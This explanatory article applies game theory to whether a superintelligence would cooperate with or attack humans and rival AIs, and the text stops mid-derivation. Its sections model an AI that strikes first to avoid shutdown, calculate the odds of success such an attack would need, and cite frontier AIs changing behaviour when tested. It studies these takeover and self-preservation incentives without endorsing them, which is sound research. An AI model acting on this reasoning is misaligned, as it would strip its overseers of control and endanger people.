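# Would a Superintelligence Choose Cooperation or War? Incentives, First Strikes and Verifiable Promises Not to Attack

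## The question, the players and the basic model of war and bargaining

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain that matters strategically. AI safety researchers, philosophers and international relations scholars study whether such a system would live in peace with its rivals or attack them. The rivals could be other AI systems, humanity, or states with powerful AI of their own. If the superintelligence could not be sure of beating them, it would have to weigh a peaceful share of the world against a gamble on having all of it, without knowing its rivals' plans. That uncertainty alone might make a first strike attractive, meaning a cyber, physical or other attack that disables a rival before it can act. Much of the research therefore concerns promises not to strike first, and how one side could check the other's promise. The research draws mostly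 on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the study of why states go to war.

### Who might fight

Two AI systems could come into conflict over fairly ordinary things. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, lists the division of computing power, legal settlements, payment for the systems' labour, and the written specification of a successor they train together.

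There is a small literature on conflict between an AI and humanity. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the standard theory of war between states to AI systems with broadly human abilities, and concluded that bargaining between them and us is unusually likely to fail. In most policy writing, however, the players are states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which any state that bids for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres. They think the leading AI powers are already in that position.

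The players can also change during a contest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state racing towards superintelligence may lose control of it, and the AI could then become the dominant power itself.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses an AI's "preferences" as a summary of what the system reliably does, which requires no theory of machine minds. It is enough that the system acts as if it pursued goals, and that those goals can differ from the ones its developers intended.

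### Decisive strategic advantage

The choice between peace and attack is a strategic problem only while no side has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all rivals and stay dominant without suffering unacceptable retaliation. A side with such a lead can ignore its rivals' intentions. Whether it spares them depends on its own goals, so game theory is little help in analyzing its choice.

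The part of the definition about retaliation is the hardest to meet. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leader must reduce the expected harm from a counterattack to below a disastrous level, and that it is "not at all clear" anyone will be able to. The leader's advantage also depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a state does not automatically become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week early. A rival that always stays nearly as capable is unlikely to lose its standing.

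For states, nuclear weapons are the central issue in this dispute, because a nuclear power can destroy an opponent's cities without first defeating its army. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender can also add decoys and hiding places, and many of these measures don't require advanced AI.

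Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees. He argues that the high cost of military engineering has protected nuclear forces so far. If AI made that engineering far cheaper for only one state, the other could no longer afford to keep up.

Pimpale's argument is about money and mostly doesn't answer Fearon's point about testing, because even a cheap attack would be untried. But Fearon's argument applies only to those who have nuclear weapons to hide. It doesn't cover an AI system whose rival can reach its servers, and Fearon says outright that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. His conclusion is therefore fairly strong for a contest between nuclear states and weak for the other pairings. Even between nuclear states, a false belief could start a war. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns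 that leaders may act on what they fear a rival's AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do.

### One dominant AI or several

With AI systems as the players, the corresponding dispute is over how many of them would survive the first contest. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call this the polarity problem, and in a draft paper they reduce it to three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leading system needs to prepare and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long the follower needs to protect itself. The lag is how far the follower trails behind. The follower starts late by the length of the lag, so its defence is ready only after lag plus defence time, and the leader ends up alone if

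attack time < lag + defence time.

If the illustrative figures are in days, the leader almost certainly wins with a lag of about 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single survivor falls to about 0.3 percent. The rule favours attackers, because a follower that can defend exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses by the length of its lag.

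That version assumes that a leader able to win will attack. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the systems choose whether to attack, the penalty for failure matters. Any chance of success justifies an attack if failure has no penalty, but a leader unsure of its estimates may hold back if failure brings retaliation or the loss of trade. A system that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend than to attack. Each additional rival also adds another defence that the attacker must beat in time.

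Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also leans towards several powers, for reasons more to do with how AI is developed. For one system to pull far ahead of the rest, its capability must double in much less time than the length of its lead. Millidge wrote that training a successor commonly took three to six months, so a leader six months ahead would complete one or two rounds of self-improvement before its rivals began theirs. He also suspected that returns would diminish with each round. If a leader did start to pull away, its rivals could combine against it, and a system that can beat any one of them may still lose to a coalition.

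Millidge calls confident prediction here foolhardy, with good reason. A system that learned new skills without retraining could improve much faster than one that has to build successors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes another way round the coalition, in which a country or company at the frontier seizes sources of power that nobody has yet exploited and so makes a temporary lead permanent. The coalition argument also requires the followers to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out before the leader is ready. This is the polarity inequality again, with a slower defender. A long period with several powers is plausible if the race is close, but much less so if one developer is a year ahead.

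### Payoffs, equilibrium and two small games

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In each cell of the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, notes that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of an arms race.

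| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. Arming is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to arm and get 1, even though both would get 3 if they both disarmed.

Repeating the game can make cooperation possible if the players care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives now to a payoff one round ahead. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9 today. Suppose the game repeats without end and each side stays disarmed until the other arms, after which it arms for good. Staying disarmed is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Arming is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Staying disarmed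 is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so sufficiently patient players can both remain disarmed. This result depends on the victim surviving to punish the betrayal, and a successful first strike may leave no later rounds.

In an assurance game each side prefers peace if the other keeps it, but prefers to attack if it expects an attack.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
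| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This case has two equilibria, one in which both sides keep the peace and one in which both attack. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will keep the peace with probability q, peace is worth 4q to A and attack is worth 3q + (1 − q), so peace is better when q is above one half. War follows if each side thinks the other is more likely than not to attack, even if neither is greedy.

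*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a game in which human authorities either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace can hold only if the AI expects to lose more than it gains from confrontation. If it expects to gain or break even, conflict is the only equilibrium. The AI has more to gain by fighting if it expects the humans to try to shut it down.

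The effect of a checkable promise depends on which of the two games the rivals are playing. In the assurance game, good evidence that the other side will keep the peace is enough, because each side then wants to keep it too. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same evidence raises the payoff for betrayal from 1 to 5, so peace requires changing the payoffs.

### The bargaining range

Both tables leave out negotiation. Rivals who can see a war coming can also offer each other terms. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of when they should accept.

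Two sides, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. War costs them c_A and c_B, in the same units as the prize, so it is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. The costs can include sanctions as well as losses in battle. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a superintelligence cooperates when humanity can credibly impose sanctions on it.

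Now let A's share in a peaceful deal be x, which leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any deal in which

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

These deals make up the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, exactly what the two sides would destroy by fighting.

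Say that A is somewhat stronger, with p = 0.6, and that war would cost each side 0.15. War is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, so both prefer any share for A between 0.45 and 0.75. If they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, in line with their chances in war, each is better off by the 0.15 that it did not spend on fighting. Other values show how the range moves:

| Case | p | c_A | c_B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
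|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Same damage, prize ten times as valuable | 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.585 to 0.615 |
| A close to a decisive advantage | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.97 to 1 |

The middle row matters for superintelligence because the costs of war are measured relative to what is at stake. If the prize is control of the long-run future, even terrible damage may be a small fraction of its value, which would narrow the bargaining range but not close it. In the bottom row a deal still exists, but A will accept nothing below 0.97, so a peace that both sides prefer to war can still be very bad for the weaker side. Mohseni stresses the same point about humanity and AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for humans that can be less than they had before the AI existed.

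Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers strong. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of the whole prize to the certainty of half. And the prize must be divisible. Energy and computing power divide easily, and where a prize does not, the two sides can use side payments or lotteries (Fearon's example is of Mafia families who drew lots for construction contracts). An AI whose goal was worthless without total control would break the second assumption. Yet provided that the loser honoured the draw, even that AI would do better to draw lots for the whole prize than to fight for it with the same probability p of winning, because it would avoid the losses of fighting.

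The model rules out some familiar explanations of war. Expecting to profit from fighting is not enough to explain why A would fight, because A may prefer what it can get in peace. In the worked example, A expects to profit by 0.45 from war but would rather have 0.6 in peace. The lack of a higher authority to stop the two sides doesn't explain much either, since it doesn't show why either would accept the losses of a war. As long as fighting involves some loss, the simple model always has a deal that both sides prefer, and very capable agents ought to be good at finding it. The remaining question is what could make them fight anyway.

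## When attacking pays better than cooperating for a single superintelligence

In Fearon's model the two sides can always make each other offers, but a superintelligence might never receive one. Its developers could keep it running on their own terms, with the power to switch it off, and it would have to choose between accepting that and fighting. Several researchers have tried to work out what each choice would be worth to it. Their answers differ a lot, mainly because some treat humans as a danger to the AI and others treat humans as its suppliers.

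### An AI that humans might switch off

The simplest comparison is in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In each time step under human control, the AI earns a reward r for continuing its work, and humans permanently shut it down with probability p. The AI discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. If it attacks, it loses a one-off amount C and earns no reward in that step. After that, it earns r in every step, with no risk of shutdown.

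Suppose first that it cooperates. It is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. Cooperation is therefore worth

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Attack is worth

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and attacking is worth 99r − C, so attacking is better if C is below about 49r. A patient AI would give up the reward from up to about 49 steps of ordinary work to remove a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step.

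A less patient AI would accept a much smaller loss to attack. At γ = 0.9, the limit is only 3.7r, even if the risk of shutdown is 10 percent per step. At γ = 0.5, with an even chance of shutdown at every step, the AI would not attack even if its only loss were the present reward, because it cares little about later rewards.

Saklakov uses this comparison to conclude that a peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI would lose by fighting. If the AI would gain, the humans do better to strike first than to trust it. If it would exactly break even, the conclusion needs an extra assumption, because the AI can't do better by attacking and mutual peace still meets the usual definition of an equilibrium. But the humans would then be trusting a system with no reason to prefer peace.

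They may also be unable to tell which case they are in. Finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete information is a PSPACE-complete problem, a kind that nobody expects to have a fast general solution. Saklakov infers that checking an advanced AI's incentives could be at least as hard. But these worst-case results don't rule out checking a system designed to be easy to check.

The model assumes that the AI can gain only safety from winning, since its reward per step is the same before and after the attack. With no risk of shutdown (p = 0), cooperation would be worth 100r and attack 99r − C, so the AI would never attack. Humans could therefore make peace more attractive by making shutdown rarer. At p = 0.001, the largest C at which the AI would still attack falls from 49r to 8r. But humans would be giving up some of their control and relying on the assumption that the AI wants nothing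 else from victory. If taking over the world's resources doubled its reward per step, a successful attack would be worth 198r − C, which beats cooperation whenever C is below 98r, even with no threat of shutdown.

Saklakov also assumes that the AI can escape shutdown only by attacking. He relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, for almost all reward functions in a broad class of settings, the best policy avoids being switched off. That does not make attacking the best policy, since a real system might instead argue its case, bargain, or become so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off.

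### How sure of winning the AI must be

In Saklakov's model an attack always succeeds, which is a large assumption for an AI that by hypothesis cannot be sure of winning. He does not relax this assumption, but suppose the attack succeeds with probability s and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Attacking is then worth sγr/(1 − γ) − C. For γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0, this beats cooperation only if 99s is more than 50.25, so the AI needs a chance of success above about 51 percent. If the AI loses C = 20r whether or not the attack succeeds, it needs about 71 percent.

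The 51 percent is an accident of the example, in which the AI discounts the future by 1 percent per step and also faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown. Other values give very different thresholds for a free attack:

| γ | p | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful attack | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 91r | 99r | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50r | 99r | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9r | 99r | 9% |
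| 0.999 | 0.01 | 91r | 999r | 9% |

Uncertainty about winning strongly restrains an AI that expects humans to leave it running, but does little to restrain one that expects shutdown soon, which would attack with about a one-in-eleven chance of winning. As the last row shows, a very patient AI would accept the same chance when the risk of shutdown is only 1 percent per step, because even a small risk, repeated over a long future, removes most of the value it could have had.

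Comparing an attack now with never attacking also relies on the AI's prospects staying the same. Saklakov notes that the analysis is more complicated if waiting makes success more likely or easier to achieve. An AI whose capabilities are growing might cooperate for now because its chances of success are still poor, so its good behaviour today would be weak evidence of what it will do later.

### An AI that wants what humans produce

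In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson assumes a different motive. The AI gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it.

Thompson begins with a case in which humans can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or keeping a bond it had posted. The AI moves first, and if it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. The humans will punish theft if recovering the zinc and imposing the penalty costs them less than the theft does. If the AI expects this, it will buy the zinc. If punishment would cost more than the theft, the humans won't punish it, and the AI will steal.

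This game's weakness is that a first strike would hit the people who do the punishing. Thompson accepts that sanctions won't work on an AI stronger than any government, and he drops them from his other models.

He next supposes that there are several equally strong AIs, each able to rob the humans in its own area but not those in a rival's. The humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can seize everything now, and earn less once people have left, or it can skim off an amount small enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it can still take in each later period after a seizure. With δ as the AI's discount factor, skimming is at least as good if

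T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by seizing everything, and the left-hand side is the discounted income it gives up. With made-up values of S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI skims if δ is 0.5 or more. This protection disappears if the AIs collude or if people can't move.

Thompson finds some reason for restraint even when people are trapped under a single dominant AI. The same inequality applies, but taking everything now reduces future income because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more zinc. A patient AI will therefore tax them and leave them enough to keep working. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why some autocrats don't simply loot their subjects. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, in which a patient owner would provide healthcare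 and education only as far as they raised the value it could extract.

Thompson's last case is an AI with a single opportunity to take what it wants, so the prospect of future taxes can't restrain it. Humans can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. It will pay if the discounted value of the zinc is at least what it could get by ignoring humans and using its effort elsewhere. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. This is probably his least convincing case, because billions of people would have to hold back their output together, and the model doesn't let the AI force them to work.

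Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans cannot punish the AI and have nowhere else to go, and the AI is too short-sighted to value what humans would produce later.

The last of these conditions conflicts with Saklakov's result. Patience makes an AI dangerous in Saklakov's model but makes it hold back in Thompson's. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed as a way to reduce power-seeking, could make a powerful one more predatory. Both results are correct given their assumptions. A patient AI values its future highly, so it has more reason to remove people who might end that future and to spare people who contribute to it. Real humans would probably both threaten and contribute to its future. Knowing that an AI is patient therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it would attack,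 unless we also know how much it fears from people and how much it gets from them.

### Trade under human law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law could make trade more attractive than attack. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the theory of war to AI. They consider AI systems within a wide range around human ability, but think parts of their argument also hold for much more capable ones.

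They argue that today's law pushes both sides towards conflict. A company owns its AI systems, and it will want to replace one that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can't pursue its own goals once that happens, so it has reason to resist, and the authorities would take the owner's side. Each side also has reason to make its attack decisive, since a surviving opponent could regroup and retaliate. Salib and Goldstein represent the result as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the humans' payoff first:

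| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help here, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Giving it a right not to be deleted helps only if the payoffs can be divided so that both sides are better off. Suppose the AI works mostly for human purposes and gets 1,500, while the humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share. The AI would still need more than 1,000, which would leave the humans with less than 3,000, so no division would satisfy both. The humans could also withdraw the right later,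 and would gain by doing so.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Instead, they have in mind many ordinary deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack. The game then becomes an assurance game, so peace is possible but not guaranteed. Legal rights would also help the two sides settle on peace by giving the AI some evidence that humans intend to trade.

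The arithmetic leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but this is true only for an extremely patient AI. With one deal per round and a discount factor of δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 300 at δ = 0.99 and 3,000 at δ = 0.999. It exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only when δ is above 0.9994. Their figures are only schematic, and an AI could make billions of deals at once, so trade might still be worth more than attacking. But each round of trade would have to be worth enough (more than 50 at δ = 0.99), because no number of later rounds could make up for a shortfall.

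They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about human societies, but weaker evidence about a partner that might one day replace all the workers on the other side with machines.

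A more immediate worry is that an AI could spend its legal earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI able to win might still prefer to trade if continued trade were worth more than victory. They would also make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and they would not give it a right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. The reply is reasonable, but extra power raises the value of attacking by making success more likely and reducing the AI's losses. Someone would also have to enforce those conditions against an AI that was getting stronger.

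Salib and Goldstein's game has only two players, and adding more can make conflict either more or less likely. A company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so a company may be more willing to attack than humanity as a whole would be. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI system with something to gain by attacking could draw all the others into a conflict. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a more hopeful case. It proposes that AI systems should own their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computing power they need. It argues that they would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other, and an AI that helped to abolish human property could put its own at risk.

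That might deter some systems, but AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. European settlers in the Americas upheld property law among themselves while taking land from the people already living there. The argument works only if breaking the rules when dealing with humans endangers the rules among AIs, and it isn't clear why it would if every AI could easily tell violations against humans from violations against AIs.

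### If humans become unnecessary

Thompson's argument and Salib and Goldstein's both depend on people remaining useful to the AI. Their main reason for thinking this could last is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would lose the lawyer $500 of billable work, so she hires the accountant even though she is twice as fast.

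An AI short of computing power could be in the lawyer's position. If it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible, any computing time it uses to steer repair robots is lost to that search, so it might prefer to pay people to look after its servers. This holds however capable the AI becomes, provided that people don't use much of the resource it is short of. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let humans starve.

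The argument from comparative advantage shows that an AI gains more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but it leaves out the option of attacking them and taking their resources. Suppose a worker produces 10 units of value for the AI, and the AI could get 15 by running its own machines on the land and energy the worker uses. Trading with the worker is still better for the AI than ignoring the worker, but getting rid of the worker and using those resources itself is better than either.

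The same point applies to Thompson's inequality. He assumes that the AI earns less after it has seized everything, because people produce less. If machines could use the seized resources better than people did, the AI's later income would rise instead. In the earlier example, raise s from 2 to 7 and leave S at 10 and T at 6. The AI would then hold back only if δ were at least 4/3, but a discount factor can't exceed 1, so even a perfectly patient AI would seize everything. Short-sightedness, one of Thompson's three conditions for the worst outcome, is therefore unnecessary when machines can make better use of the resources that keep people alive.

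Thompson thinks that an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, and that the danger would come from side effects such as pollution, which people could pay it to reduce. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since the AI would have no use for what they own, or, if it were much stronger, could take anything it did want. Even an AI that needs no human labour may want land and energy.

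An AI that relies on people to make its chips and run its power stations would harm itself by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein give some reasons why human work could stay valuable for longer than most people expect. For example, human hands may remain better than robots at some delicate jobs, and training data for some kinds of work may be hard to get. But an AI that could foresee the end of this dependence would have a reason to wait for it, so dependence can delay an attack without ruling it out.

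The expense and destruction of a war could still deter an AI that has no use for people. Salib and Goldstein point out that the AI could ignore them only if its weapons were cheap, killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and worked too fast for anyone to destroy those things out of spite. It would also have to be confident that all this would work the first time. These conditions would be hard to meet, and Fearon's doubts about untested disarming strikes apply here too. I think this deterrent would do more than comparative advantage to restrain a superintelligence that already has its own robots and factories.

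### How much is left to win

Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* gives a reason for peace that doesn't depend on either side being useful to the other. He writes about great powers with advanced AI, but the reasoning could apply to an AI system too. He expects the technology to create so much wealth that a secure share would be worth almost as much as all of it. He assigns each side a payoff of 95 for mutual cooperation, 100 for winning a contest for domination, and −100 for losing it.

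With these payoffs, a bid for domination that succeeds with probability s is worth 100s − 100(1 − s), or 200s − 100. This is more than 95 only if s is above 97.5 percent. A side with so much to lose and so little to gain should be very reluctant to make the attempt.

Drexler says informed and rational states would choose cooperation if they had confidence in each other. His numbers support this only if cooperating states can also defend themselves. Against a rival that is certain to lose, he values domination at 100 and cooperation at 95, so attacking is still slightly better. He does have strong defences in mind, since he thinks advanced AI could design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with ways to verify that they are defensive. He thinks governments mostly overlook this possibility. If the defences gave an attacker even a 5 percent chance of failure, cooperation would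 be the better choice.

The small gap between 95 and 100 is the weakest part of the argument. Drexler notes that it reflects only material welfare and may understate the value of things like crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. For an AI the gap could be far larger. A system that wants as many paperclips or prime numbers as possible gets roughly twice as much from twice the resources, however much it already has, so abundance gives it less reason to keep the peace than it gives a player whose wants can be largely satisfied. If half the world is worth 50 to it and the whole is worth 100, the chance of success it needs to justify attacking falls from 97.5 to 75 percent, or to 50 percent if it values defeat at zero instead of −100.

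Where the shared gains are large, Drexler thinks one side may have to push the other towards them, which he calls coercive cooperation. The pressure is meant to overcome ignorance, institutional habit and distrust, and to lead to a settlement that benefits both sides. He would rely more on warnings than on threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to impose a punishment that may also hurt the side that carries it out, whereas a warning describes what would happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an uncontrolled arms race.

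A warning works only if the other side believes it. Drexler suggests that if a state understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, that may show hostile intent, and its rival would naturally build up its forces in response. But a state could also refuse because it doubts that the proposed defences would work, or suspects that the inspections are meant to find its weak points. It would then see the rival's build-up as preparation for an attack.

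## Why war can happen when both sides would lose by it

In the basic model, both sides always prefer some deal to fighting, so an explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching or keeping one. Fearon thinks rational states face two main obstacles. The first is private information, since a side may know something about its own strength or resolve and have good reason to hide it. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one would later have reason to break it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that researchers had focused too much on private information and that many wars make little sense without commitment problems.

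### When both sides expect to win

Suppose A and B each believe that they would win a war with probability 0.7, and that it would cost each of them 0.15 of the prize. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to each, so neither will accept less than 0.55. Their demands add up to 1.1 and there is only 1 to divide, so no division satisfies both. More generally, if A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, a deal exists only if

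p + r − 1 < c_A + c_B.

The left-hand side measures how far the two estimates overlap. Here the overlap is 0.4, which is more than the combined costs of war, 0.3, so the two sides can't make a deal. If each side expected to win 60 percent of the time, the overlap would be 0.2 and a deal would be possible.

At least one side must be wrong, and rational agents ought to notice this. Fearon relies on an argument by the game theorist John Harsanyi that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, they must know different things, and they would discover a deal if they shared what they know. We still need to explain why they don't share it.

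War can happen partly because a side that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate, so its rival discounts what it says. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of the Soviet Union, which reportedly had the same fighter planes circle back and fly over a parade again to make its air force look larger.

A side may also be unable to prove its strength without losing the advantage behind it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces and had based its plan of attack on that intelligence. Fearon points out that explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it, and that they would not have believed Japan if it had simply said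 its army was good. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that secrecy can break down if a side can prove how strong it is without exposing the source of its strength. The strongest sides gain by doing so, and their rivals then take silence as a sign of weakness, so sides of middling strength have to reveal theirs too. A secret software flaw would be an extreme case where this doesn't work. An AI that could use one to shut down its rival's datacentres would be in a strong bargaining position, but the rival would repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

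The two sides can also agree about who is stronger and still fight, if one doesn't know how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of what is in dispute. A's losses from fighting would equal 0.15 of the disputed total. B's would equal either 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. B will accept a demand for 0.65 in either case. If A demands 0.85, B accepts if its losses would be high and fights if they would be low, which leaves A with 0.45 on average. The larger demand is worth more on average if A thinks B's losses are more likely to be high than low. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they are high, the larger demand is worth 0.73, so A does better by running a 30 percent risk of war.

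A could ask B how much a war would hurt it, but B would say "very little" whether or not that was true. In July 1914, German leaders dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster for this reason. Expensive actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a side that didn't want to fight would hesitate to take them, but they also make war more likely.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that these problems would be unusually bad between humans and AI, because nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Testing may not settle the matter either, since frontier AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, according to Rendall and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues also note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that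 a rival had already broken into its systems, so both sides might think they had a good chance of winning.

Most of this shows only that such a war would be hard to predict. As Goldstein admits, two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He expects them to disagree because AIs and humans may reason from evidence in different ways, because each may bluff, and because many humans may assume that an AI could never beat them. By Fearon's strict standard, different ways of reasoning and overconfidence count as failures of rationality, not as effects of private information. But Fearon suspects that limited reasoning explains more disagreements about strength than secret information does, since he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances because an opponent stood firm. A superintelligence might avoid that mistake, but its human rivals might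 still make it.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell observes that in 1939 the British government became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. This is hard to explain with models in which uncertainty is the only cause of war, because a fully informed side in those models would always rather make the necessary concessions, however large, than fight. Powell concludes that some wars must have another cause.

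### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if the balance of power is changing. Fearon shows this by extending the bargaining model over time. The prize is now worth 1 in every period, forever, so with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. A is the rising side. It would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in any later one, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. War costs B a one-off amount C. In each period A chooses its share of the prize, and B accepts or fights.

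If B attacks immediately, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − C.

If it waits, A will use its new strength to demand so much that B does no better by accepting than by fighting. B's prospects from the second period on are then worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − C. The most A can do to keep the peace is to give B the entire prize in the first period, so waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − C].

Subtracting this from the value of attacking and multiplying by (1 − δ) shows that B does better to attack if

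δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²C.

This is Fearon's condition. If the damage is instead spread evenly over all periods, at c_B = (1 − δ)C per period, it becomes

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)c_B.

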